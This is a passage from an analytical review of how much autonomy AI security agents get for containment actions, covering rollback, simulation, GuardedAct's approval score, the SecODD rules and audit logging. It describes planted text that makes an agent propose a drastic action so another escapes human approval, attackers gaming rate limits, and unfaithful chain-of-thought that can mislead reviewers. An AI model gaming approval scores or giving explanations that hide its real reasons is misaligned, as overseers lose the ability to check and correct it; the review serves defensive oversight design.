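Designers often let software act alone when people can undo the action, but they disagree about which actions qualify. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) propose a system for security operations centres that treats ending a live session as reversible, but destroying a credential or disconnecting a host as irreversible. Microsoft's operators, however, can release an isolated machine at any time.

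In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort 536 tools that AI agents use into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". They put changes to access, credentials and availability in the fourth class, "hard to recover", and recommend asking a person every time. Taken literally, this recommendation would rule out automatic host isolation and credential revocation.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing reversing a technical change with reversing its consequences. An administrator can re-enable a disabled account in a minute, but a nurse who could not open the rota has still missed her shift, and a delayed payment run has still missed the bank's deadline.

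Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever made the change must be able to restore that state alone, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Disabling an account usually meets the first two conditions, but it fails the third once a resulting missed payment leads a supplier to stop a delivery.

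Even ending a session can destroy unsaved work. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved writing in a rich-text editor, and neither recovery method they tried restored it in Chromium, Firefox or Safari. They did not test forced sign-outs, but an employee writing a long report could lose work in a similar way.

Whether revoking a credential is reversible depends on what uses the credential and how the software revokes it. The technical change may be impossible to undo, and restoring the old state may be a bad idea anyway. If the software deletes a key by mistake, the company normally issues a new one, because the old one might have leaked after all. Replacing one person's password takes a call to the help desk, but replacing a key that forty programs use could take days. Temporarily disabling that key would stop the same programs, but an administrator could restart them all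 by enabling it again.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers the more practical test of whether people can reverse the action within a time the organisation can tolerate. An hour without an account may be tolerable for most office staff but is too long for a payroll clerk on the last afternoon of the month. By this test, whether an action is reversible can depend on when it happens and whom it affects, so a fixed label for each type of action will sometimes be wrong.

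The labels are also a matter of judgement. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and agreed with the draft class for only 75 of 148. For 67 of the other 73, Sufi rated the action as harder to undo than the draft class indicated.

### Whether the rollback works

Rollback means returning a system to its state before the action. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called STRATUS saves the state before each repair, logs its actions, and reverses them if the fault gets worse. *POLAR* objects that people can audit this kind of rollback only after the action has run, which is too late if a step turns out to be irreversible.

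Restoring the saved state can also do new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then made a legitimate change to it. Restoring the original file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A method that reversed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work in the four cases where they had changed different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the method left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

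The tests did not cover restoring access rights, but the same problem could occur there. Suppose the software saves an employee's permissions, removes them, and restores them the next day. If the personnel department withdrew the employee's access to payroll in the meantime, restoring the saved permissions would give it back. The rollback should reverse only the software's own change, and should stop if someone else has since altered the same setting.

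Official undo commands need testing too. Git, a program that records versions of code, has a documented way to undo a saved change. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this method restored the files, but if the user was merging two versions at the time, it lost the record of the merge.

A rollback also needs something to trigger it. Habibi and Leon-Garcia's system watches the cluster for a set period after each repair and reverses the repair if a warning condition appears. Response times on a website soon show whether a repair has worked. Isolating a laptop gives no such signal, because the suspicious traffic stops whether the machine was compromised or clean. Software could still watch for side effects, such as a sudden drop in completed payments, and reverse the action when they exceed a threshold. That would limit the harm of a mistake, but it would also release a server that an attacker controls.

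### Simulation before execution

*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes a digital twin, an isolated copy of the machines and services that an attack has affected. The software tries a response on the copy before using it on the real system. This can catch mistakes such as isolating the only DNS server.

*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) also replays the suspected attack in the digital twin. If the replay does not leave the traces that analysts found on the real network, the diagnosis is probably wrong. A match is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because innocent activity might leave the same traces.

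Simulation adds delay. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured an average delay of 8.2 seconds per action in GuardedAct, their system for repairing faulty online services. That is nearly a third of the fastest breakout time CrowdStrike reported, 27 seconds.

The twin can also miss the most serious effects of an action, because GuardedAct replays only the last five minutes of activity and projects the effects 60 seconds ahead. A server that runs payroll at midnight would look almost idle at three in the afternoon, so cutting it off would seem harmless. Cai and colleagues also assume that their map of service dependencies is complete, but few companies have such a map for their whole network.

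Vallabhaneni and colleagues promise a simulation and a rollback script for every action, but they tested neither. They measured how well the system recognised attacks in the Los Alamos login records, which Canale also used, and found 91% precision and 87% recall. Because these were records of past logins, there were no live machines to isolate. The system took a median of 6.3 seconds to show the analyst a recommendation, which does not include the time to act on it. The trained part of the system can only query four sources of evidence or give a verdict.

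The paper is also inconsistent about who must approve actions. One passage allows reversible containment to run automatically once a second language model has checked the reasoning, but another requires a person to approve every change to the infrastructure. A company adopting the design would have to choose between these rules before the simulation or the rollback mattered.

### GuardedAct's score

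GuardedAct combines simulation and reversibility in one number. Cai and colleagues built it for failures such as memory leaks, and did not design it for attacks. A language model proposes repairs from a list of five types, and the simulation estimates the blast radius of each. Here blast radius means the number of nearby services that the repair would slow down or break, with busier services and longer disruptions counting for more. Each repair then gets a score:

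1 − (blast radius / largest blast radius among the candidates) × (1 − r)

The value r ranges from 0 to 1 and represents how easily operators can undo that type of repair. Cai and colleagues set it from only 30 past recoveries, an average of six per type. A repair that scores 0.6 or more runs automatically, and the others go to a person. The last column follows from the formula.

| Repair | r | Score if it is the largest candidate | Runs automatically if its blast radius is |
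|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier configuration | 0.90 | 0.90 | Any size |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 0.45 | Up to 73% of the largest |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.30 | Up to 57% of the largest |
| Drain a service of its work | 0.20 | 0.20 | Up to 50% of the largest |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 0.10 | Up to 44% of the largest |

A repair's score depends on what else the model proposes. For example, a hypothetical repair with an r of 0.3 and a blast radius of 10 scores 0.30 and goes to a person if no other candidate has a larger blast radius. If the model also proposes a repair with a blast radius of 40, the first repair scores 0.825 and runs automatically, although its own effects have not changed. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a longer list of proposals is more likely to include something drastic.

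An attacker could deliberately use one suggested action to get another past human approval in a containment system. Planted text might persuade an agent to suggest both disconnecting the whole network and isolating the payment server. The suggestion to disconnect the network would go to a person, but its presence could let the system isolate the payment server automatically.

Restoring an earlier configuration has the opposite problem. It can never score below 0.90, so it would run automatically even if the simulation predicted that it would break every service. Dividing by a fixed blast radius instead of the largest candidate's would fix the first flaw, and an absolute ceiling would fix the second. Cai and colleagues already label each blast radius as low, medium or high by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but their published decision rule does not use the labels.

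The score also leaves out the probability that the system has located the fault correctly, so a repair scores the same whether that probability is 5% or 95%. In terms of the threshold rule, the score is a rough measure of C and includes neither p nor B. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a repair can look safe in the simulation and still run against the wrong service.

They tested GuardedAct on a sample social network with 30 running components, and caused each of five faults 100 times.

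| | Model acts freely | Model limited to five repairs | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within five minutes | 64% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services harmed by the repair | 25.6% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Failed repairs rolled back successfully | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Limiting the model to five types of repair accounted for more than half of the reduction in harm. Of these measures, it needs the fewest resources, since it requires no simulation and no reviewer. The rest of the reduction required sending about a third of the actions to people. The recoveries presumably include repairs that a reviewer approved almost at once, and a real reviewer might take longer than five minutes.

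Two results are hard to reconcile. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 let more repairs run automatically and raised recovery to 94%. Removing the cut-off let even more run, but recovery fell by 14 to 20 percentage points. Both could be true if the few repairs that score below 0.3 cause nearly all the damage, but Cai and colleagues do not show this. They tested the system only on this benchmark and recommend trying it on larger industrial systems.

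### Results from a live network

The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) predicts that software will gain authority through many narrow permissions for reversible actions rather than one broad one. Malik (2026), who works on networking for Microsoft's Azure cloud, describes a similar approach on a major cloud provider's network in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*. The agents may act only on assigned devices, and the system limits how often they act and how many devices they affect at once. Before taking a device out of service, the system checks that others can carry the load. If the network gets worse afterwards, it restores the saved settings.

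Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults and act unnecessarily in under 5% of cases, and that customers have never noticed the effects of the unnecessary actions. If so, the limits made a modest error rate tolerable. But Malik doesn't say how many actions the agents took, so readers can't work out how rare serious failures must be for none to have been noticed. He also writes that the safeguards stopped every potentially harmful action from reaching the live network without verification. But the system sometimes had to roll actions back, so some actions did reach the live network and failed the checks there.

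The result may not apply to containment, because a cloud network has spare devices ready to replace the one the agent removes, while an employee has no spare account and a small company may have only one payment server. An intruder, unlike a broken router, can also adapt to the limits by waiting for an isolation to expire, using up the hourly cap, or looking for the accounts on the protected list. Barbieri and colleagues, Silva, and Vallabhaneni and colleagues designed their systems for attacks, but tested them only on emulated networks, simulations and recorded data.

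## Rules: granting, auditing and withdrawing authority

A company that limits its software to 50 isolations an hour still needs someone to set that limit, check that the software stays within it, and lower it when things go wrong. Recent proposals for such rules all call for a company to grant authority for one kind of action at a time, so that permission to isolate a laptop gives the software no power over the payment server.

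### Permitted combinations

*SecODD* takes its central idea from self-driving cars. A manufacturer may approve its software only for certain conditions, such as motorways in dry weather, and a person must drive everywhere else. An organisation would do the same for cyber defence by listing the permitted combinations of asset, time, data sensitivity and response. The table adapts the proposal's example of such a list.

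| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Machines outside the live service; accounts confined to a test environment | Access roles in live systems; customer-facing services |
| Time | Normal supervised operation; approved periods with few changes | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal or low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
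| Response | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke the whole organisation's credentials; change policy across several organisations |

An action has to pass every row. The software may normally isolate a test machine that holds internal data, but not during a migration. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the software may only give advice. The organisation can approve any set of combinations, such as isolating laptops at any hour but servers only by day.

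The example's asset rule allows the software to revoke test accounts, but its list of permitted responses includes no revocation, and its forbidden list covers only organisation-wide actions. This leaves it unclear what the software may do in common cases, such as when one employee's session is stolen. The time rule is also hard to reconcile with the earlier case for giving software more authority at night, because it allows automatic action only under supervision or in an approved quiet period. A company that wants protection at night would have to approve those hours explicitly.

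### Control states and tiers

Under *SecODD*, the software is always in one of four states. In the advisory state, it proposes actions and a person decides. In the reversible state, it acts alone, but only if people can undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it takes more drastic actions that the organisation has authorised in advance, and a person must review them afterwards. In the halt state, it stops and keeps only minimal authority. An alarm, a human override or a failed update can change its state.

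The proposal also asks organisations to estimate the probability that a qualified person can override the software within a set time. A company could estimate this with drills. If an analyst managed the override within ten minutes in 38 of 40 drills by day and 24 of 40 at night, the estimates would be 95% and 60%. An auditor can check these figures more easily than a vague promise of "human oversight", but they measure only whether a person could step in. If that person caught wrongful actions at the 46% rate from Bono's trial, about 28% of wrongful actions at night would be stopped within ten minutes.

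Obligations accumulate across three tiers. Advisory software needs only ordinary AI governance. Software that takes reversible actions also needs a risk assessment, logs, an override, tested rollback and prompt safety updates. The top tier, for high-impact actions, adds formal authorisation, independent validation, financial responsibility and reporting to an outside registry.

*SecODD* puts credential revocation in its top tier, "high-impact automated", and requires two people to approve any action in that tier that affects identities. Software therefore could not revoke credentials without prior human approval, despite the tier's name. Taken literally, the rule would require two approvals even to end one employee's session.

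### Seven conditions for an audit

Under the proposal, an organisation that meets seven conditions qualifies for a "Mitigation Safe Harbor". This is a way to show that the organisation took reasonable care, but it gives no legal immunity.

| Condition | Evidence the organisation must have |
|---|---|
| Declared limits | Numbered versions of the permitted combinations and a list of forbidden actions |
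| Human oversight | Advance authorisation of high-impact actions, and review within a set time |
| Independent evaluation | Results from simulated attacks and audit mode, within the declared limits |
| Tamper-evident logs | Inputs, versions, scores, commands and overrides |
| Updates | Installation of safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline |
| Working override | Regular rehearsals of rollback and of overrides through more than one channel |
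| Incident reports | Reports to the registry within 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days |

The proposal requires the organisation to have the software independently tested but sets no maximum error rate or other standard for passing, so software that is wrong half the time could qualify. The deadline for updates could also leave too little time to test the new version as required.

After an incident, an auditor scores the responsibility of the organisation that deployed the software. The score is a weighted sum of three penalties: one for acting outside the declared limits, one that grows as the chance of human intervention falls, and one for breaking any of the seven conditions. In the example above, with every weight set to 1, a night-time action within the limits scores 0.4 and a daytime action outside them scores 1.05. The score does not reflect whether the containment was correct or how much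 harm it did. *SecODD* presents it as a guide to the investigation and leaves each organisation or regulator to set the weights.

### A migration and a clock fault

The proposal applies these rules to two hypothetical incidents. In one, the wrongful isolation mentioned earlier, an agent mistakes an approved bulk migration for ransomware. It isolates an application server, ends the server's sessions and freezes the account the application runs under, which disrupts a service that customers use.

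The auditors find that the evidence was complete, a person could have intervened in time and the rollback worked. But the action fails the test of declared limits because the organisation had not included the migration in them. They mainly blame the organisation for not passing on its schedule of changes, but also fault the supplier for not testing how sensitive the agent was to unusual data. From then on, the agent may advise but not act when it has no information about changes. It loses its authority if it keeps making mistakes on the same class of critical machine.

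The agent seems to have broken no rule that existed at the time, so the audit has found a fault in the rules. The audit's choice of tier is harder to defend, because it treats all three actions as reversible, although the proposal elsewhere cites freezing this kind of account as an example of a high-impact action. In the top tier, two people would have had to approve the freeze, and one of them might have known about the migration.

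In the other incident, maintenance puts a company's clocks out of sync. Employees' one-time login codes depend on the time, so many of the codes fail. An agent mistakes the failures for an attacker trying stolen passwords and revokes everyone's credentials. The company had given the agent that power without telling it about the maintenance, testing it on clock faults or limiting how many accounts it could affect. The agent alerts a person only after it has acted.

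This action fails the tests for declared limits and human oversight, so the agent loses its top-tier authority. *SecODD* recommends that software never revoke a whole organisation's credentials by default. It suggests milder measures, such as limiting login attempts, blocking particular sources or asking for extra proof of identity. Asking for extra proof could cause the same lockout if the proof is another code that depends on the clock.

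These audit results follow from the assumptions in each story, and nobody measured them on a working system. The pass marks are defaults that each organisation can change. One requires 95% of the necessary records, so an organisation with 19 of 20 would pass even if the missing record was the command itself. Another requires people to complete 95% of overrides within the time limit. A company whose night shift was regularly late could still pass if most of its overrides happened by day.

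### An exception that reopens the limits

*SecODD* allows exceptions to its list. If the signs of ransomware are severe and there is a fresh attestation (recent proof that a system has not been tampered with), the software may temporarily isolate a live server that the limits would otherwise protect, because a real attack on such a server can do great damage.

However, in the migration story the agent wrongly detected ransomware on exactly such a server. If the signs had looked severe enough, the exception could have permitted the wrongful isolation that the limits were meant to prevent. Attestation would not have helped, because untampered software can still mistake a migration for ransomware. An attacker could also trigger the exception by planting false signs of ransomware.

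The formal definition applies exceptions only to combinations that are already permitted, but the example applies one to a forbidden combination. An organisation that wants an exception should make it depend on something the detector can't produce by itself, such as confirmation from the server's owner that no migration is under way.

### Expiry dates and a named person

The Security Autonomy Matrix is a simpler tool, a table that a security leader can fill in without any formulas. It has one row for each workflow in which an AI agent could make a mistake that is costly or hard to reverse. In each row, the leader sets the agent's autonomy separately for five classes of action:

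- reading data
- writing, which means changing something that the agent can put back without a saved copy
- sending messages outside the team
- spending money or other resources
- deleting, which includes destroying anything that people would have to restore from a copy or rebuild

The levels run from L0 to L4. At L0 a person does all the work, and at L1 the agent only advises. At L2 the agent acts after a person approves each action. At L3 it acts within set limits and passes exceptions to a person, and at L4 it acts alone and a person audits it later. Moving an action from L2 to L3 therefore removes prior human approval.

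Isolating a machine and disabling an account both count as writing, so the matrix is less strict about disabling an account than the top tier of *SecODD* is. But writing includes isolating either a spare laptop or a payment server, so the row also has to specify which machines the agent may isolate. Resetting a password would probably count as deleting, because the agent could not restore the old one without a saved copy.

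Each row also lists an accountable person, the point at which someone can approve or reverse an action, the harm that remains possible, and the events that would reopen the decision. The accountable person is responsible for granting the authority, even if they were off duty when the agent used it. *SecODD* divides responsibility among organisations, making the deploying company responsible for the limits and logs, the vendor for unsafe updates, and the infrastructure provider for delivering evidence. This division helps in disputes between companies, but it does not ensure that anyone inside the deploying company notices when a permission is no longer justified.

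Every permission in the matrix has an expiry date. If the accountable person does not renew it, any level above L2 drops to L2, and the agent has to ask for approval again. A missed renewal therefore can't leave an agent acting alone indefinitely, but it could leave suspect laptops connected overnight while the agent waits for approval. The company therefore needs a reminder before the expiry date.

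One suggested rule is to review the agent after people have undone two of its actions in a quarter. How well this works depends on how often the agent acts. Suppose people undo every wrongful action and no others. If the agent acts 13 times in a quarter and its precision has fallen to 90%, there is only a 38% chance of a review that quarter. If it acts 100 times and its precision is a steady 99%, there is still a 26% chance of an unnecessary review. A busy agent needs a trigger based on the share of its actions that people undo, and an agent that seldom acts may need a review after a single mistake.

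### Calculating autonomy from trust

The levels in Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, are similar, but a formula helps to choose among them. It uses scores from 0 to 1 for the task's complexity, its risk and the analysts' trust in the software:

autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk matter. Trust is a weighted average of how well the software explains its decisions, how well it has performed and how certain it is. A result of 0.4 to 0.6 means a person approves critical actions, 0.7 to 0.8 means the software acts alone except in unusual cases, and 0.9 or more means full autonomy. Some results, such as 0.65, match no level.

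In this formula, high trust cancels out risk. Suppose the weights are equal and the software scores 1 for explanation, 0.7 for performance and 0.9 for certainty. Trust is then 0.87, and autonomy for an action with medium complexity and the highest possible risk is 0.90. If a performance score of 0.7 means that the software was right 70% of the time, it could revoke everyone's credentials unsupervised, although the earlier example put the threshold for that action at 83%. Mohsin and colleagues do not give values for the weights, but complete trust gives full autonomy for any action, whatever the weights are.

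Researchers tested a language-model assistant called CyberAlly in exercises at a simulated port with 55 virtual machines to show how trust might grow. Attackers tried to falsify depth readings, disrupt a conveyor belt and interfere with driverless trains, while defenders worked with the assistant. The share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, the time to investigate an incident from three hours to one, and the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. The paper concludes that CyberAlly earned the trust placed in it.

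None of these figures measures trust. Mohsin and colleagues report no questionnaire, no rate at which analysts accepted or overruled the assistant, and no values for their trust formula. They say analysts checked everything at first and later intervened only when necessary. Either well-founded trust or automation bias could explain that change. Planting errors, as Bono did, would have helped to distinguish them.

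It is also unclear how much authority CyberAlly had. The paper says it needed approval for major actions, but also describes it as isolating machines with "partial or even full autonomy". Analysts reversed some unintended blocks, but the paper doesn't report how many. An earlier paper about the system, *CyberAlly* (2025), describes it only as making recommendations to analysts. The exercises suggest that such an assistant can speed up a team's work, but they don't show that it could be trusted to isolate machines without approval.

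### What official guidance allows

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, suggests that organisations consider letting security tools automatically quarantine malware or move a compromised machine to an isolated network. It recommends more firmly that staff be able to choose containment actions themselves, either instead of the automatic ones or in addition to them. It lists disabling hijacked accounts under eradication, the stage after containment, where it also accepts some automation.

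The document does not specify how sure a tool must be before it acts. NIST's *Incident Response* page explains that the details of incident response change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one document to cover, so each company has to set its own thresholds.

Guidance on AI agents is stricter. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also advise that a person approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it, and that the agent never decide when approval is necessary. The guidance focuses on agents built on language models, so it is less relevant to older kinds of automatic response.

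The agencies' examples of actions that need approval include system resets and deleting critical records, but not isolating hosts or disabling accounts. Each organisation has to classify those two actions by their likely impact and how easily people can reverse them. Isolating a laptop could reasonably count as low-risk, unlike cutting off a payment server. The agencies' approval rule is based only on the harm an action could do (C in the threshold rule), and leaves out the harm an attacker could do while the agent waits for approval (B).

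For actions with moderate stakes, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring several agents to agree. This may offer little protection if the agents make the same mistakes, as the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested seemed to. The agencies' advice on changing an agent's authority is more useful. They recommend increasing autonomy in stages, reducing it after failures, automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and preventing it from changing its own permissions.

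### A record that other people can check

To decide whether an agent should keep its authority, people must be able to reconstruct what it did. Rerunning the agent may not help, because it can respond differently to the same prompt, so the company has to record each decision as it happens. Most of the items below come from *SecODD*.

| What to record | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|
| Original alerts and log entries, with their source and time | Whether the evidence existed, and who could have planted it |
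| The machine's owner and any planned changes | Whether there was an innocent explanation |
| Versions of the model, its instructions, the policy and the playbook | Whether the company had tested the version that acted |
| Confidence, and the other actions considered | Whether the confidence met the threshold, and whether a milder action was available |
| The command and its result | What happened to the machine or account |
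| Overrides and rollback | Who ended the disruption, and how long it lasted |
| What investigators later found | Whether the containment was right |

The last item is not on the proposal's list, but a company needs it to calculate precision. The company should also keep similar records for a sample of the cases that the agent cleared, to estimate how many attacks the agent misses.

The agent must not be able to alter these records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. *SecODD* also proposes a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the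 company should send copies through a one-way channel to a separate store. An intact chain shows that nobody has changed the record since the software wrote it, but the evidence in it could still be false.

Logs can also mislead reviewers when an attacker acts through a trusted agent. In one of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a small tool that a purchasing agent uses, then approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because they show the agent doing its usual work. A containment record should therefore also show which person, program or alert caused the agent to act.

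NIST recommends protecting the integrity of incident records and limiting who can read them, since they may describe security weaknesses or name employees suspected of wrongdoing. An employee who was wrongly cut off may still deserve an explanation, which the company can give without releasing the full record.

### Why the agent's explanation is not enough

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can serve as the record of why an agent isolated a machine only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer.

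Experiments give reasons to doubt that an agent's stated reasoning shows what drove its decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers placed hints in questions and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. The models changed their answers, then gave logical-sounding reasons that left out the real cause. In an SOC, an agent might isolate a laptop because an old note called its owner careless, and then cite only the login records.

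*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, however, cites research which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. An agent's notes during a long investigation may therefore be more reliable than its explanation of a quick verdict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it does not mention a hint, which is plausible because no short explanation includes everything. But omissions are still a problem for a reviewer. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses research showing that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

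In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers focused on chains of thought and found that about 21.7% explicitly relied on the written reasoning to explain what the model was doing. Mohsin and colleagues likewise expect written reasoning to make security decisions more transparent, and their formula gives an agent more autonomy when it explains itself well. An agent could then gain authority by giving convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reaches its verdicts.

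The agent's explanation can still help a reviewer decide where to look, and the company can test whether the evidence the agent cited affected the verdict. If the agent cites a log entry, the company can remove the entry and run the agent several times on the same case. If the verdict stays the same, the agent did not need that entry to reach it.

### Granting isolation and taking it back

Suppose a company with 12,000 laptops wants an agent to isolate them without approval. All the figures in this example are invented.

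The agent runs in audit mode for three months. Analysts handle the same alerts without seeing its verdicts and investigate a sample of the cases it cleared. The agent would have isolated 40 laptops, and the analysts find that 37 of them were compromised. If the cases are independent, this supports a precision of at least 80% at 95% confidence. Two of the three mistakes involved engineers' testing tools, so the company excludes engineers' laptops from the permission. The trial included no servers, so it provides no basis for letting the agent isolate them.

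For the next month, the agent isolates laptops only after an analyst approves. The company mainly uses the month to test whether the command works, whether the help desk knows what to tell people and how quickly an analyst can release a laptop. Analysts are slower at night, but the company accepts this because few employees work then. After the month ends, the head of the SOC signs the following permission.

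| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Isolate employees' laptops at any hour, leaving email and chat working |
| Exclusions | Servers, engineers' laptops and any laptop due for a planned change |
| If information about changes is missing | Ask for approval |
| Limit | 10 laptops an hour |
| Accountable person | Head of the SOC |
| Expiry | Six months |
| Reasons for review | Two wrongful isolations in a quarter, or a new model or detection rule |

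In the first ten weeks, the agent isolates 30 laptops, all correctly. Then one evening, the IT department installs a new backup program on 300 laptops. The program rewrites many files quickly, so the agent mistakes it for ransomware. The agent isolates ten laptops before it reaches the limit. The on-call analyst switches the agent back to requiring approval and releases the laptops 40 minutes later.

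The agent's explanation covers only the rapid file changes that resembled ransomware. The record is more useful because it includes the agent's check of the calendar of planned changes. The calendar's connection had failed that morning, so the check returned an empty reply. The software took this to mean that no changes were planned, when it should have treated the information as missing and asked for approval.

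The company now has to decide how much authority to withdraw, and for how long. The agent has been right in 30 of 40 isolations, or 75%, still far above the 1% threshold for a laptop in the earlier example. By that example's figures, the ten mistakes cost about 5,000 dollars, while stopping one real attack at night saves 50,000. Requiring approval for every isolation for several months could therefore cost more than the mistakes did. But all ten mistakes had the same cause, and without the limit the agent might have isolated all 300 laptops.

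The next day, the company changes the calendar check so that every reply must include the time of the last update, and a reply counts as missing if that update is more than an hour old. It tests the change by replaying the recorded events, and this time the agent requests approval. The head of the SOC then restores automatic isolation for every detection rule except the one based on file changes, which returns to audit mode.

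That rule stays in audit mode until the IT department has again installed software on many laptops, because an ordinary week would not test the repair. If the agent asks for approval during that installation, the head of the SOC can sign a new permission for the rule with an earlier expiry date. The company also needs to know whether the rule distinguishes backup software from ransomware when the calendar is wrong. If it doesn't, the company should require a second sign of an attack, in addition to file changes, before the agent acts.
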